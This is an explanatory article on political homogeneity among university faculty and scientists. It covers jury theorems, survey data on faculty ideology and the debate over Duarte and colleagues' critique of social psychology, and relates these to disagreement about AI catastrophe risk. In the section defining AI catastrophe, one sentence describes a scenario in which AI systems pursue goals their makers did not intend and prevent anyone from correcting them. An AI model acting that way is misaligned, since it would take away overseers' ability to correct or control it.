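# Political uniformity among scientists and the politics of AI risk views

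## Why experts' politics might matter to the value of their agreement

University faculty in the United States lean left politically, and conservatives are rare in some fields. In 2015, the psychologist José Duarte and colleagues argued that this imbalance weakens social psychology. Social psychologists, sociologists and economists have since disputed whether researchers' politics distort their findings. There is a similar dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who study it expect a catastrophe, others think the danger is remote or imaginary, and people in each camp sometimes attribute the other camp's view to its politics. Both disputes concern how political homogeneity, where nearly all members of a research community share a broad political outlook, affects the value of their agreement.

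### Why agreement is evidence

Most people cannot check claims about vaccines or the climate for themselves, so they rely on agreement among experts. The mathematical argument for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who published the first "jury theorem" in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a group of people who each answer a yes-or-no question. It assumes that each person has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than a half, and that their answers are independent, so learning that one person is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of a group of 101 about 98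 percent.

People who never speak to each other can still violate the independence assumption, because the same cause may act on all of them. The encyclopedia's examples include evidence that everyone has seen, concepts and methods that everyone has learned, and even noise or heat in the room. Suppose every judge on a panel hears the same witness, who seems honest but is lying. Each judge reasons alone, votes in secret and convicts an innocent person. Twenty more judges would probably do the same. This is a shared error, a mistake that members of a group make because one cause acts on all of them. In the extreme case, 101 experts all take their answer from one assumption, which has a 60 percent chance of being true. The group then has a 60 percent chance of being right, even though it is unanimous. Real groups fall between this case and Condorcet's.

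Adding members can even do harm. When each member of a group is more likely to be wrong than right, as judges are when they face a skilled liar, a larger majority is less reliable than a smaller one. So a large consensus is most valuable when the common cause leads members towards the truth and most misleading when it leads them away from it, and an outsider often cannot tell which it does.

A shared political outlook could be a common cause of this kind. Suppose all the economists in a field want a higher minimum wage, and each collects separate data on how a rise affects jobs. They recheck their code when a result shows heavy job losses, because that seems odd to them, but send a result that shows none straight to a journal. Nobody cheats or copies, yet their errors all lean towards understating job losses. In a politically mixed field, some errors would lean the other way, and somebody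 would have a motive to recheck the results that others welcomed.

Experts' shared politics can weaken the value of their agreement only if politics bears on the question and the evidence leaves room for judgment. A field made up entirely of Democrats can count the moons of Saturn as well as any other. What experts know may also influence how they vote, rather than the reverse. *Scientists' political donations reflect polarization in academia* (Kaurov, 2023) describes a loop in which Republicans lose trust in science, their party's policies reflect the loss, and academics move further left in response. Where political uniformity does produce shared error, outsiders should give the group's agreement less weight, but they should not conclude from this that the group is wrong.

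### Members, publications and findings

Arguments about politics in science often conflate who belongs to a field, what it publishes, and whether its findings are wrong. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

The political make-up of a field is the easiest to measure. A political skew is a difference between a group's political make-up and that of a comparison population, such as all American adults. It can arise without discrimination. In *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi (2026) point out that liberals may find academic careers more attractive than conservatives do. Their review comes from Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes viewpoint diversity (variety of political or intellectual outlook) in universities, which makes the concession somewhat more credible.

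A field's published research can mislead even if every result is correct, because some questions go unasked and some results go unpublished. The political scientist David Primo gives an example from finance. Before a political backlash in 2021 against investing by environmental and social criteria, the top journals carried virtually no papers that questioned the returns to such policies. Such papers began to appear afterwards. Primo admits that the cause is hard to prove. Editors may have rejected sceptical papers before the backlash, but the backlash may also have drawn researchers to a question that few had thought worth asking.

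Counting the Democrats in a field does not show that its findings are wrong. It also does not show ideological bias, which is an effect of researchers' political preferences on their questions, methods, results or judgments of others' work. A study of teaching illustrates the difference between a skew and its supposed effect. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) compared students at one selective state university who took the same course under instructors of different parties. The students did move left during college, but taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors lowered a student's chance of ending up a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professors' politics might still influence their research more than their students, but the study makes it harder to infer an effect from a skew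 alone.

### The political make-up of American academia

Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi reviewed 24 studies of American faculty published between 2012 and the autumn of 2025. Nearly all found more liberals than conservatives, but the ratio ranged from 2:1 to 82:1. Both extremes call for caution. The highest comes from a 2022 survey by Harvard's student newspaper, in which 82 percent of respondents called themselves liberal and about 1 percent conservative. The unrounded shares, 82.46 and 1.46 percent, give a ratio of about 56:1. With so few conservatives, a handful of respondents can change the ratio considerably. The lowest comes from a national survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, in which only about 2 percent of the faculty approached responded.

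Ratios also leave out everyone in the middle. The table gives percentages. The flagship figures come from Baum and colleagues, and the rest come from Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi's review. HERI is the Higher Education Research Institute in Los Angeles, whose long-running faculty survey aims to represent the whole country.

| Group and measure | Left or Democratic | Right or Republican | Neither or unknown | Ratio |
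|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE national survey, 2022, self-description | 49 | 26 | 25 | 1.9:1 |
| 33 state flagship universities, mainly party registration | 41 | 12 | 47 | 3.4:1 |
| HERI, 2022–23, self-description | 56 | 13 | 32 | 4.4:1 |
| HERI, 2016–17, self-description | 60 | 12 | 28 | 4.9:1 |
| Yale, 2025, registration and donations | 66 | 1.8 | 32 | 37:1 |
| Harvard, 2022, self-description | 82 | 1.5 | 16 | 56:1 |

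In broad surveys, roughly 60 percent of faculty are on the left, compared with the 25 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal. Another two or three in ten faculty members are in the middle. The extreme ratios come from elite universities, which researchers study far more often than community colleges or religious institutions.

Disciplines differ politically as much as universities do. Langbert and Stevens (2021) counted 42 registered Democrats for every Republican in anthropology, 27 in sociology, 4.5 in chemistry and 3 in economics. In a survey of social scientists at research universities by Koss (2021), 68 percent of economists and 94 percent of anthropologists said they were on the left. Chin and colleagues (2025) found that in one unnamed state's public university system, Democrats made up 58.5 percent of registered faculty in social work but 39 percent in computer science,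 which trains many AI researchers.

The size of academia's present lean to the left is more certain than whether academia has moved left over time. In HERI's series, 44.8 percent of faculty described themselves as far left or liberal in 1998, and by 2016–17 the figure was 59.8 percent. The rise was uneven. Ricketts's *Professoriate Tacks Left* reports 62.7 percent in an earlier round, up from 55.8 percent four years before. The 2022–23 figure was 55.9 percent, but too few institutions took part for HERI to weight the answers to represent the country, so the apparent fall may only reflect who replied.

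Tyson and Oreskes, a literary scholar and a historian of science, argue that part of the rise in the HERI series is a change of labels. The survey asks one question about politics and none about policy. Among Democrats generally, the share calling themselves liberal rose from 28 percent in 2000 to 51 percent in 2018, so a professor could have moved from "middle of the road" to "liberal" without changing an opinion. This is a good objection, but relabelling cannot explain a change in donations. Kaurov, working with Tyson, Oreskes and another colleague, matched about 100,000 scientists to federal donation records and found that support for Republicans had fallen much more steeply among scientists than among the public over forty years. Party registration followed a different pattern. In the state that Chin and colleagues studied, the Democratic share of registered faculty fell by 7 points between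 2014 and 2024 and the Republican share by 4, while the unaffiliated share rose by 11.

The measures differ because they count different people. Registration data omit foreign citizens and anyone else who has not registered, and some states publish no party affiliation. At the average flagship university in Baum and colleagues' data, 29 percent of faculty were unregistered and 18 percent were registered but belonged to neither major party. Excluding the unregistered raises the Democratic share from 41 to 57 percent.

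Donation records cover only people who care enough to give. Primo scored faculty donors at 55 leading universities by the politicians they supported, and placed the typical donor close to Senator Bernie Sanders. The education writer John K. Wilson, quoted in Reason's *Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left' Than Bernie Sanders* (2026), called the study worthless because neither the donors nor the colleges were representative. That is too strong, since the study does describe the most politically active faculty at prominent universities. But Baum and colleagues' figures support his point about donors. At the flagships, 40 percent of Democratic faculty donate, compared with 27 percent of Republicans, which by itself would turn a ratio of 3.4:1 among faculty into about 5:1 among donors.

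Asking people to describe their own politics reaches those whom the other two methods miss, if they answer. In a 2007 study by the sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons, people who didn't reply at first were slightly more conservative than those who did, so surveys may undercount conservatives. Political labels also hide differences of opinion. The Cohen Center for Modern Jewish Studies surveyed more than 2,200 faculty at research universities in 2025 and found that most called themselves liberal but held a wide range of views on controversial issues.

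Results can differ widely even within one state. In a 2022 state survey of Florida's college system, 25 percent of instructors called themselves conservative and 16 percent liberal, the only result of its kind in Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi's review. The faculty union had told members to ignore the survey. At Florida universities, the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) found that nearly nine of every ten dollars that faculty and staff gave to politics went to Democrats. The first figure covers how college instructors describe their politics and the second covers donations by university employees, so neither can substitute for the other.

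### Left and right, libertarian and authoritarian

All these measures place people on a single line, from left to right or Democrat to Republican. Evans, Heath and Lalljee (1996), in *Measuring Left-Right and Libertarian-Authoritarian Values in the British Electorate*, argued that describing voters' basic values takes two scales. Their left–right scale covers equality, including whether government should redistribute income to the less well off. Their libertarian–authoritarian scale covers personal freedom, including views on the death penalty, censorship, obedience in schools and the right to protest. When they interviewed British voters in 1985, the answers sorted into two groups that matched the two scales. A year later, people's scores on both scales had barely changed, but where they placed themselves on a left–right line was much less stable. Of 216 people asked what "left" meant, 39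 did not know.

"Libertarian" here means favouring personal freedom over authority, so a socialist can be libertarian. In American politics the word usually also implies support for a minimal state and low taxes, which are positions on the right of the equality scale.

A single left-right axis describes the politics of people in the technology industry poorly. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed several hundred founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. Three quarters had backed Hillary Clinton for president. Large majorities wanted higher taxes on the rich and universal healthcare, and 96 percent supported same-sex marriage. Yet 82 percent thought it too hard to fire workers and 74 percent wanted unions to have less influence, which put them close to Republican donors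 on regulation. Only 24 percent wanted a state that does nothing beyond defence and policing, compared with 68 percent of Republican donors, so they were not libertarians in the American sense either. Even separate economic and social axes describe the founders poorly, because their views on taxes and regulation are both economic but point in opposite directions.

Founders are not AI researchers, and the survey is nearly ten years old. But Stanford computer science majors, unlike biology majors, already shared many of the founders' views, so the pattern may extend to people who go on to work on AI.

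The public argument over AI does not follow the left–right line closely either. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing ideologies instead of two sides. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts six, including two separate populist camps and a "Tech Right" that expects abundance from AI. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist ally of President Trump, both told a Washington gathering in September 2026 that AI carries potentially catastrophic risks. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred an order from the president.

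### What AI catastrophe means

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. In the usual scenario, AI systems become more capable than people, pursue goals their makers did not intend, and prevent anyone from correcting them. Lost jobs, fraud and unfair automated decisions are serious harms, but the term excludes them because societies can recover from them. Informed people disagree sharply about the danger. The concerned think catastrophe is likely enough to demand action now, while the dismissive think it is too unlikely or too speculative to justify that, and many people hold views in between. No past case can settle the matter, so each side has to reason from present systems, theory, and guesses about how companies and governments will behave. A person's general outlook can affect such reasoning more than it can affect a laboratory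 measurement. Outsiders also have to rely more on counting experts, which makes them more vulnerable to any error the experts share.

Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether political homogeneity damages a field's findings, so that a politically mixed field would have reached different or better results. The second is whether it makes agreement about AI risk weaker evidence, so that a camp whose members share political views deserves less weight than its size alone would justify.

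## The case that political uniformity distorts research

Social psychologists study how people judge, influence and treat one another, so their subjects include prejudice, inequality and political belief. In 2015, *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, by Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, argued that academic psychology had lost nearly all its political diversity in fifty years. It argued that this loss can undermine the validity of research in social psychology, and that more diversity would improve it. It also argued that the shortage of non-liberals ("liberal" in the American sense, meaning on the left) probably comes from a mixture of self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination. None of the six writers, five psychologists and a sociologist, identified as conservative. One was liberal, one was centrist, two were libertarian and two declined the usual labels.

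They expected harm mainly in research on conservatives and on topics that matter to the left, such as race, gender, the environment and inequality. They worried that researchers as a group may fail to reach the truth when almost nobody wants to question a welcome result or frame the problem in another way. They did not think that most studies were wrong, even on these topics.

### How much diversity psychology has lost

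Duarte and colleagues collected all the figures they could find on the politics of American academic psychologists. In the 1920s, psychology professors reported voting Republican about as often as Democratic. From the 1930s to 1960 they favoured Democrats, though substantial minorities voted for Eisenhower or Nixon. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than 11 to 1. In *It's finally out*, Haidt (2015), a co-author, puts the ratio before the 1990s at 4 to 1 or less and attributes the jump to an older generation retiring.

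The shift to the left is well supported, but its size and timing are less certain. Some of the early figures are based on professors' memories of how they had voted. They also record party rather than ideology, from a time when liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats were common, so part of the later shift may reflect changes in the parties. Duarte and colleagues list no surveys between 1960 and 1999, so Haidt's dating of the jump is a guess.

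The evidence for social psychology in particular is recent. At a conference in 2011, Haidt asked an audience of about 1,000 for a show of hands on their politics. He counted 3 conservatives, 12 libertarians and 20 moderates, and estimated 800 liberals. Duarte and colleagues accept that this exaggerates the imbalance, since conservatives may not have wanted to raise their hands. *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* (Inbar and Lammers, 2012) reports an anonymous survey in which 85 percent of respondents called themselves liberal overall, 9 percent moderate and 6 percent conservative. Ten percent of faculty were conservative, compared with 2 percent of graduate students and recent PhDs.

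Inbar and Lammers also asked about separate issues, on which the field looked more varied. In the larger of their two surveys, 4 percent were conservative on social issues, 10 percent on foreign policy and 18 percent on economics. Respondents thought their colleagues were further left on economics and foreign policy than those colleagues said they were. Duarte and colleagues prefer the overall political label as a measure of diversity. The answers on separate issues suggest that this label misses some potential critics, though critics who hide their views can do little to correct anyone's work.

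### Liberal values built into measures

One way political uniformity can lead to error is through the design of questionnaires and experiments. According to Duarte and colleagues, values become embedded in research when researchers treat an ideological claim as a fact and disagreement with it as a mistake. Their main example is a 2010 study by Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith, which tested whether some people deny "environmental realities" because they are motivated to defend the existing social system.

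Feygina and colleagues measured denial by asking people how far they agreed with general statements about nature. Participants scored higher on denial if they doubted that present trends would soon lead to a major environmental catastrophe, or if they agreed that the Earth has plenty of resources for people who learn to develop them, that humans will eventually understand nature well enough to control it, or that the balance of nature can withstand modern industry. *Is Social Science Self-correcting?* (Duarte, 2015) mentions another item, on which people counted as deniers if they disagreed that the Earth is like a crowded spaceship.

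None of these statements is a fact that anyone could deny, because "soon", "major" and "plenty" are undefined and some of the items are predictions. A person could accept everything that climate scientists have measured and still expect engineers to find substitutes for scarce metals. To measure denial properly, Duarte and colleagues propose showing people a time-lapse film, taken over several years, of the sea rising over an island, and then asking whether the sea level was rising. Anyone who answered "no" would be denying a fact. Researchers could also ask whether the Earth's natural resources are infinite.

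This criticism is convincing but limited. The correlation between defending the social system and rejecting environmentalist attitudes still holds, but the criticism removes the grounds for calling that rejection denial. Ordinary replication would not have exposed the problem because, as Duarte points out, a second team using the same items would probably get the same result and misread it the same way.

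The article's other example is weaker. In *Authoritarian dynamics and unethical decision making*, Son Hing, Bobocel and colleagues (2007) studied people with a high "social dominance orientation", who favour some groups dominating others. Women students played the manager of a chemicals division and made decisions that set profit against ethics. High scorers made more decisions the researchers classed as unethical. Duarte and colleagues object that the researchers built feminism and environmentalism into their definition of ethics. They say that to be classed as ethical, participants had to side with a colleague in a harassment complaint on little information, and give "unspecified harms" to the environment more weight than the company's interests.

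The original materials specified that the company was illegally storing toxic waste in containers that leaked into the groundwater. Managers could pay for better containers or move production to Argentina, where the old ones were legal. Of the 20 high scorers, 14 chose an option classed as more unethical, such as moving and keeping the old containers, compared with 5 of the 18 low scorers. Few conservatives would regard concern about poisoned water as a left-wing value. Son Hing and colleagues also measured participants' attitudes to the environment and to sexual harassment beforehand. If the experiment had merely measured environmentalism or feminism, these attitudes should have predicted how ethical participants' decisions were, but they did not.

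The objection is stronger in the harassment case. A subordinate had written in a memo that women were not fit to manage, and the researchers classed refusing to support the complaint as more unethical. But they classed asking for more information as neutral, so participants could avoid being classed as unethical without taking the colleague's side. By Duarte and colleagues' standard, a better experiment would use acts that people on the left and the right both consider wrong. It could also include acts that conservatives find especially objectionable, such as disregard for private property.

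Duarte and colleagues recommend a "turnabout test" to find embedded values. A researcher imagines a mostly conservative field that publishes studies on "the denial of the benefits of free market capitalism". If that title looks biased, its liberal counterpart should too. They also treat words such as "deny", "rationalize" and "legitimize" as warning signs, because each implies that the researcher already knows which view is correct.

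### Topics that researchers avoid

Political uniformity can also affect which questions researchers ask. Duarte and colleagues think many social psychologists see history as humanity's gradual escape from oppression and inequality, and prefer topics that fit that story. Their first example is the accuracy of stereotypes. They say social psychologists had described stereotypes as inaccurate since the 1930s without evidence. Clark McCauley, one of the field's few open conservatives, tested this assumption with a colleague in 1978. Dozens of later studies found substantial accuracy in stereotypes, which Duarte and colleagues call one of the most robust results in social psychology.

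A fair study of this question doesn't assume the answer. For example, researchers can ask people to estimate what share of a group did not finish high school and compare the estimates with official figures. This works only for beliefs about measurable facts, and the article concedes that some stereotypes are too crude to test. Its assessment of the evidence also relies heavily on a review by Lee Jussim, one of the article's six authors.

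Research on prejudice had a similar gap. Psychologists had long linked prejudice to the right, but the groups they asked about were mostly of low status or left-leaning, such as African Americans and communists. When John Chambers, Jarret Crawford and others added groups associated with the right, they found that conservatives were strongly prejudiced against the left-leaning groups and liberals against groups such as religious Christians. To study prejudice soundly, researchers therefore need to include both kinds of group and examine who is prejudiced against whom, instead of why conservatives are prejudiced.

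Duarte and colleagues credit these corrections partly to the researchers' politics, since McCauley is a conservative and Chambers a libertarian. But Crawford, another of the six, calls himself a liberal, and he wrote in a post for In-Mind that his research had taught him to ask questions whose answers might conflict with his own beliefs. Duarte and colleagues accept that liberals can do this, and claim only that the field would correct such errors sooner if it had more non-liberals.

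This form of bias is the hardest to measure, because a study that nobody ran leaves no results to examine. *Rational Versus Irrational Prejudices* (2012), an earlier paper by Philip Tetlock, also one of the six, proposes asking whether bias has suppressed research that could undermine liberal positions on affirmative action, income redistribution or national security. These topics can guide a search, but listing them is not evidence that anyone suppressed research on them.

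### Mistaken portraits of conservatives and liberals

When a field has few conservatives, its members may also mischaracterise conservatives and, as a result, describe liberals too favourably. In the article's example, Bob Altemeyer compared people's views on mandatory school prayer with their scores for "right-wing authoritarianism", a scale that measures deference to authority and attachment to convention. High scorers were more favourable to Christian prayer in American schools than to Muslim prayer in Arab schools, while low scorers opposed both. Altemeyer concluded that high scorers were hypocritical and rigid, and that low scorers were consistent and fair-minded.

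Crawford suspected that the question gave low scorers no opportunity to show favouritism, because they object to compulsory prayer of any kind. He repeated the study with voluntary prayer, which both groups find acceptable. High scorers still favoured Christians, but low scorers now favoured Muslims.

He then tried a situation that liberals find acceptable and authoritarians do not, in which a general publicly criticises the president. Low scorers wanted a harsher punishment for a general who criticised Barack Obama than for one who criticised George W. Bush. High scorers punished both equally. Across seven scenarios, the type of situation was a better predictor of who would be biased than ideology was. A study comparing the two sides therefore needs several situations, including some whose premise each side accepts.

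Crawford's experiments show that Altemeyer's conclusion depended on the question he chose. But Crawford also chose his own scenarios, so his experiments do not show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased in general. A later and broader review found similar levels of bias on both sides. Jonathan Baron and John Jost dispute whether the studies it pooled could show this, while *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) defends the review.

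As a simpler check, Duarte and colleagues also suggest suspecting bias when a body of research consistently portrays conservatives badly and liberals well. This pattern does not prove bias, since the two groups may really differ, but it is a good reason to examine how the researchers chose their questions.

### How opposed biases could check each other

The argument for the proposed remedy starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and neglect the rest. Intelligence does not protect people from it. In research that Duarte and colleagues cite, people with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side but no more for the other side. Courses in critical thinking reduce the bias only temporarily. People are much better at finding flaws in other people's evidence than in their own, especially when they disagree with those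 people.

Science uses this skill in peer review, in which other researchers examine a paper before a journal publishes it. But reviewers who all share an outlook, like the imagined economists who want a higher minimum wage, have little motive to check a welcome result, and some such results become accepted wisdom because nobody tried hard to refute them. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020) likewise argue in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research* that people's ordinary group loyalties do the most damage in an extremely homogeneous field.

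Two experiments offer some support. In 1975, Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript that compared left-wing student activists with other students. Every version had the same methods, but the activists were mentally healthier in some and less healthy in others. The more liberal reviewers considered the paper more publishable, and its statistics better, when the activists were healthier. The less liberal reviewers showed no such preference.

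In 1985, Ceci and colleagues sent research proposals to 150 boards that review studies on human subjects. The boards approved proposals about discrimination against white men less often than otherwise identical ones about discrimination against ethnic minorities. Both experiments are valuable because they tested actual judgments rather than opinions about bias. But they are 40 to 50 years old, and the second tested ethics reviews rather than journals' decisions about what to publish.

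Duarte and colleagues write that in a more diverse field individual biases would "begin to cancel out each other". Averaging alone would cancel little of the bias if conservatives remained a small minority. Suppose every liberal overestimates some effect by one unit and every conservative underestimates it by one unit. With 14 liberals for each conservative, the average estimate is 0.87 units too high. If the field reached the target of 10 percent conservatives that Haidt suggested in 2011, and everyone else were liberal, the average would still be 0.8 units too high. A small minority can therefore improve a field only by finding errors that the majority then recognises.

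This is why the article also relies on research about dissent. Pressure to conform to a majority holds a group together but does little to improve its judgment. A dissenting minority makes the others think harder. Sometimes the dissenters are right and persuade the group. If they are wrong, the majority's view deserves more confidence because it has survived a serious attempt to refute it. Duarte and colleagues compare conservatives today with the psychologists who challenged behaviourism, the school that once controlled the field's journals and jobs. That history shows how a dominant school can exclude rivals, although the behaviourists shared a theory of psychology rather than a political party.

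There is little direct evidence on the effects of political diversity. The article cites one experiment from 1965, in which pairs of one liberal and one conservative found more creative solutions than pairs with the same politics. Their tasks included working out how a person of average talent could become famous and how to pay for a half-built church. These tasks are very different from checking a statistical analysis. Duarte and colleagues accordingly claim only that there are grounds for "hypothesizing" that political diversity would improve the science.

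### Why conservatives are scarce

Duarte and colleagues reject the idea that conservatives lack ability. In the studies they review, social conservatism correlates with slightly lower scores on some cognitive tests, but economic conservatism correlates with higher scores. They also find little evidence that education itself makes students liberal, since students tend to move towards their peers' politics.

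Differences in interest explain more. Liberals score higher on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity, and are more interested in a doctorate when they enter college. Once a field has a liberal reputation, conservatives may decide they would not fit in. Haidt concedes that the field would lean left even without hostility or discrimination. If self-selection were the whole explanation, the article's scientific argument for diversity would stand, but its argument from fairness would be weaker.

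The main evidence for another cause comes from Inbar and Lammers's second survey. They invited all 1,939 people on the mailing list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, and 292 took part. They asked whether respondents felt a hostile climate towards their political beliefs, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("somewhat") to 7 ("very much"). Fourteen of 17 conservatives and 18 of 25 moderates chose 4 or above, compared with about 7 percent of liberals.

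Inbar and Lammers then asked about four decisions. Respondents said whether a "politically conservative perspective" would count against a paper or a grant application, whether they would hesitate to invite a conservative colleague to a symposium, and whether they would lean towards the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates. The table gives percentages. The two columns on liberals come from Duarte and colleagues' reanalysis of the answers, and the others come from Inbar and Lammers.

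| Decision | Liberals above "not at all" | Liberals at "somewhat" or above | All respondents at "somewhat" or above | All respondents who expected "somewhat" or above from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 78 | 21 | 19 | 34 |
| Reviewing a grant application | 82 | 27 | 24 | 37 |
| Inviting to a symposium | 56 | 15 | 14 | 30 |
| Hiring | 82 | 43 | 38 | 44 |

The 82 percent figure for hiring overstates willingness because it includes everyone who chose 2 on a seven-point scale. The 43 percent who chose the midpoint or above is a better measure, and it is still high. Even so, the question describes an exact tie between two candidates, which is rare, and respondents reported a leaning rather than making an actual decision.

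The sample is also weak. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Respondents resembled the society's members in sex, nationality and, apart from the youngest, age, but they may still have differed in their attitudes to conservatives. The result for hostile climate is based on 17 people.

The questions were also one-sided. Skitka (2012), in *Multifaceted Problems*, thought liberal bias probably exists but that this survey was not sound evidence for it, partly because it lacked control conditions. Inbar and Lammers never asked how respondents would treat a paper with a liberal perspective, so a reviewer who dislikes any politics in a paper would appear biased against conservatives. Inbar and Lammers replied that willingness to discriminate rose with liberalism, which a general dislike of political papers would not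 explain, and that the hiring question does not have this problem. They also argued that people underreport their own prejudice, and noted that respondents expected more discrimination from colleagues than they admitted to. But members of the same mailing list had overestimated how liberal their colleagues were, so they may have misjudged this as well.

In *The Liberal and Conservative Experience Across Academic Disciplines*, Honeycutt and Freberg (2016) surveyed 618 faculty members from many disciplines on four California State University campuses. They asked the same questions about liberals and conservatives, a comparison that had been missing. Conservatives again reported more hostility, but each side was about equally willing to discriminate against the other, according to a summary of the study by Stevens (2016). This undercuts the idea that liberals are unusually intolerant, but it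 does not help conservatives in a field where liberals make most of the decisions.

One test of actual behaviour found no discrimination. In an unpublished 2011 study, Fosse and colleagues emailed directors of graduate studies in five disciplines, posing as applicants who had worked on either the Obama or the McCain presidential campaign. The McCain volunteers received replies just as fast and warm. Duarte and colleagues respond that the study left out psychology, that the directors were answering under their own names, and that the emails mentioned the campaign only after presenting the applicant as a typical liberal student. These points are reasonable. Even without them, the result would be weak evidence about hiring, because a polite reply to an email is a much smaller commitment than a job offer.

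### What Duarte and colleagues recommend

For professional organisations, Duarte and colleagues adapted five measures that the American Psychological Association had already recommended for other kinds of diversity:

- adopt a policy against political discrimination;
- survey members about the climate for people with minority political views;
- keep a list of conservative, moderate and libertarian experts who can review papers or join editorial boards;
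- study the obstacles that non-liberal students face in training;
- attract and keep such students with awards, travel funds and other support.

They ask professors to take three steps, none of which sets a quota: acknowledge the problem openly, invite criticism from non-liberal students, and add political diversity to department statements that encourage applications from under-represented groups.

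Other recommendations concern research itself. Reviewers should apply the turnabout test to any paper on a politically charged topic by asking whether they would accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion. Researchers should admit their errors publicly. People who disagree should design studies together, a practice called adversarial collaboration, so that each side agrees to the test before seeing the result. Duarte and colleagues note that social psychologists can do this across political lines only if they can find non-liberal colleagues.

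## The case that uniformity does little harm or needs another cure

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Duarte and colleagues' article with 33 invited commentaries by other scholars. The six writers' joint reply, *It may be harder than we thought* (Crawford, Duarte and colleagues, 2015), reported near-universal agreement that social psychology is politically homogeneous and that this sometimes harms its research. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, called the support a big surprise.

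No commentator denied that political uniformity can in principle distort a field's conclusions. But several doubted that it had done much damage, and a larger number doubted that recruiting conservatives would fix the problem.

A few critics disputed the imbalance itself. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen used a database that scores parties from left to right by their election programmes. American Democrats were near the midpoint of parties in 12 other countries that produce much psychology, and Republicans were well to the right, so a field full of Democrats might be moderate. Crawford and colleagues replied that the field also leans left on other measures, such as opinions on policy. Moderates can also share an error as easily as radicals can, so a field's place on an international scale does not show whether its members would notice their mistakes.

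### Whether ordinary science removes the bias

Science has ways of catching errors that do not depend on anyone's politics. Alice Eagly, a social psychologist who favours more political diversity, argued that liberal and conservative researchers work under the same scientific rules, and that the field tends to correct bias over time. She thought Duarte and colleagues had picked a few bad studies and ignored hundreds of sound ones. Psychologists had long shown that people of all views favour information they agree with. Gordon Allport, a founder of the study of stereotypes, had written of their "kernel of truth" decades earlier. Eagly's own work on the accuracy of beliefs about groups had not angered her colleagues.

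The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that the sociologist Robert Merton's norms for science were enough to correct biased studies, if scientists judged what a person said and ignored the person's politics. Merton had described an ideal scientific community whose members are disinterested and subject every claim to organised scepticism, but he did not ask for a balance of political beliefs. The social psychologist Lee Ross added that the article offered no evidence that journals reject good research that challenges liberal views. Its evidence on bias came from surveys and experiments rather than from real editorial decisions.

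Crawford and colleagues replied that some researchers can control their biases but not all will, and described how a false idea might spread. An honest test of an effect that does not exist should produce a statistically significant result about 5 percent of the time. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one can raise that rate to 30 or even 60 percent. Researchers may also be three to five times more likely to submit a significant result than a null one, and journals may be three to five times more likely to accept it.

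On the lower figures, 30 of every 100 studies of the nonexistent effect appear to find it, and each of these is nine times as likely to be published as each study that doesn't. About four in five published studies would then report an effect that doesn't exist. This can happen in any field, even one with no politics. Political homogeneity adds a shortage of people who want to run the opposing test.

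Crawford and colleagues also raised the best objection to their sketch, that it contains no evidence that biases accumulate and omits professional norms that might stop them from doing so. But they pointed out that a leading journal had just published the same kind of argument about race, in which small unconscious biases add up to large effects on society. They wrote that a consistent scholar must accept both arguments or reject both. That holds only if the evidence for the assumptions is equally good in both cases, and they accepted that people would dispute whether it is.

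Peer criticism does sometimes work. A well-known 2003 review linked conservatism to mental rigidity, mostly from questionnaires, and a 2010 review of behavioural tests found much weaker results. Ordinary methods are worse at catching a slanted description of a correct result. Scott Lilienfeld, a clinical psychologist, quoted a paper that described conservatives as having more grey matter in a part of the brain that processes threats, and suggested that they might be more sensitive to danger. One could equally say, from the same scans, that liberals have less grey matter there and might be less sensitive to danger. Researchers commonly choose the first framing, and replication would not expose the slant, just as it would not have exposed the loaded items on environmental denial.

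Stephen Ceci, who ran the 1985 experiment on ethics boards, and Wendy Williams proposed a test of peer review much like the 1975 one. Reviewers would rate the rigour of one study presented in two versions with opposite political implications.

### Self-selection and other professions

Many professions lean left or right. The statistician Andrew Gelman and the sociologist Neil Gross compared professors with military officers, who are mostly conservative Republicans, and with journalists and business executives. People choose work that suits them, and nobody proposes recruiting liberal officers to balance the military. John Hibbing, Kevin Smith and John Alford, who study the psychology of politics, argued that social science puts off conservatives because they tend to see human nature as flawed and hard to improve, which makes research on social problems look pointless, and because they dislike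 open-ended questions more than liberals do. If so, a friendlier climate would attract only a few more conservatives.

In a 2004 survey of 15,569 undergraduates, cited by the psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, 19 percent of liberals had wanted a doctorate before starting college, compared with just under 10 percent of conservatives. In a class with equal numbers of each, that would yield about two liberal doctoral students for every conservative one, far short of the 14 to 1 that Inbar and Lammers found in social psychology. But preferences can compound. If liberals were also twice as likely at each step to choose psychology, to choose social psychology, and to stay, the ratio would reach 16 to 1 without any discrimination. Hostility can compound too, so the final ratio cannot show which of the two produced it.

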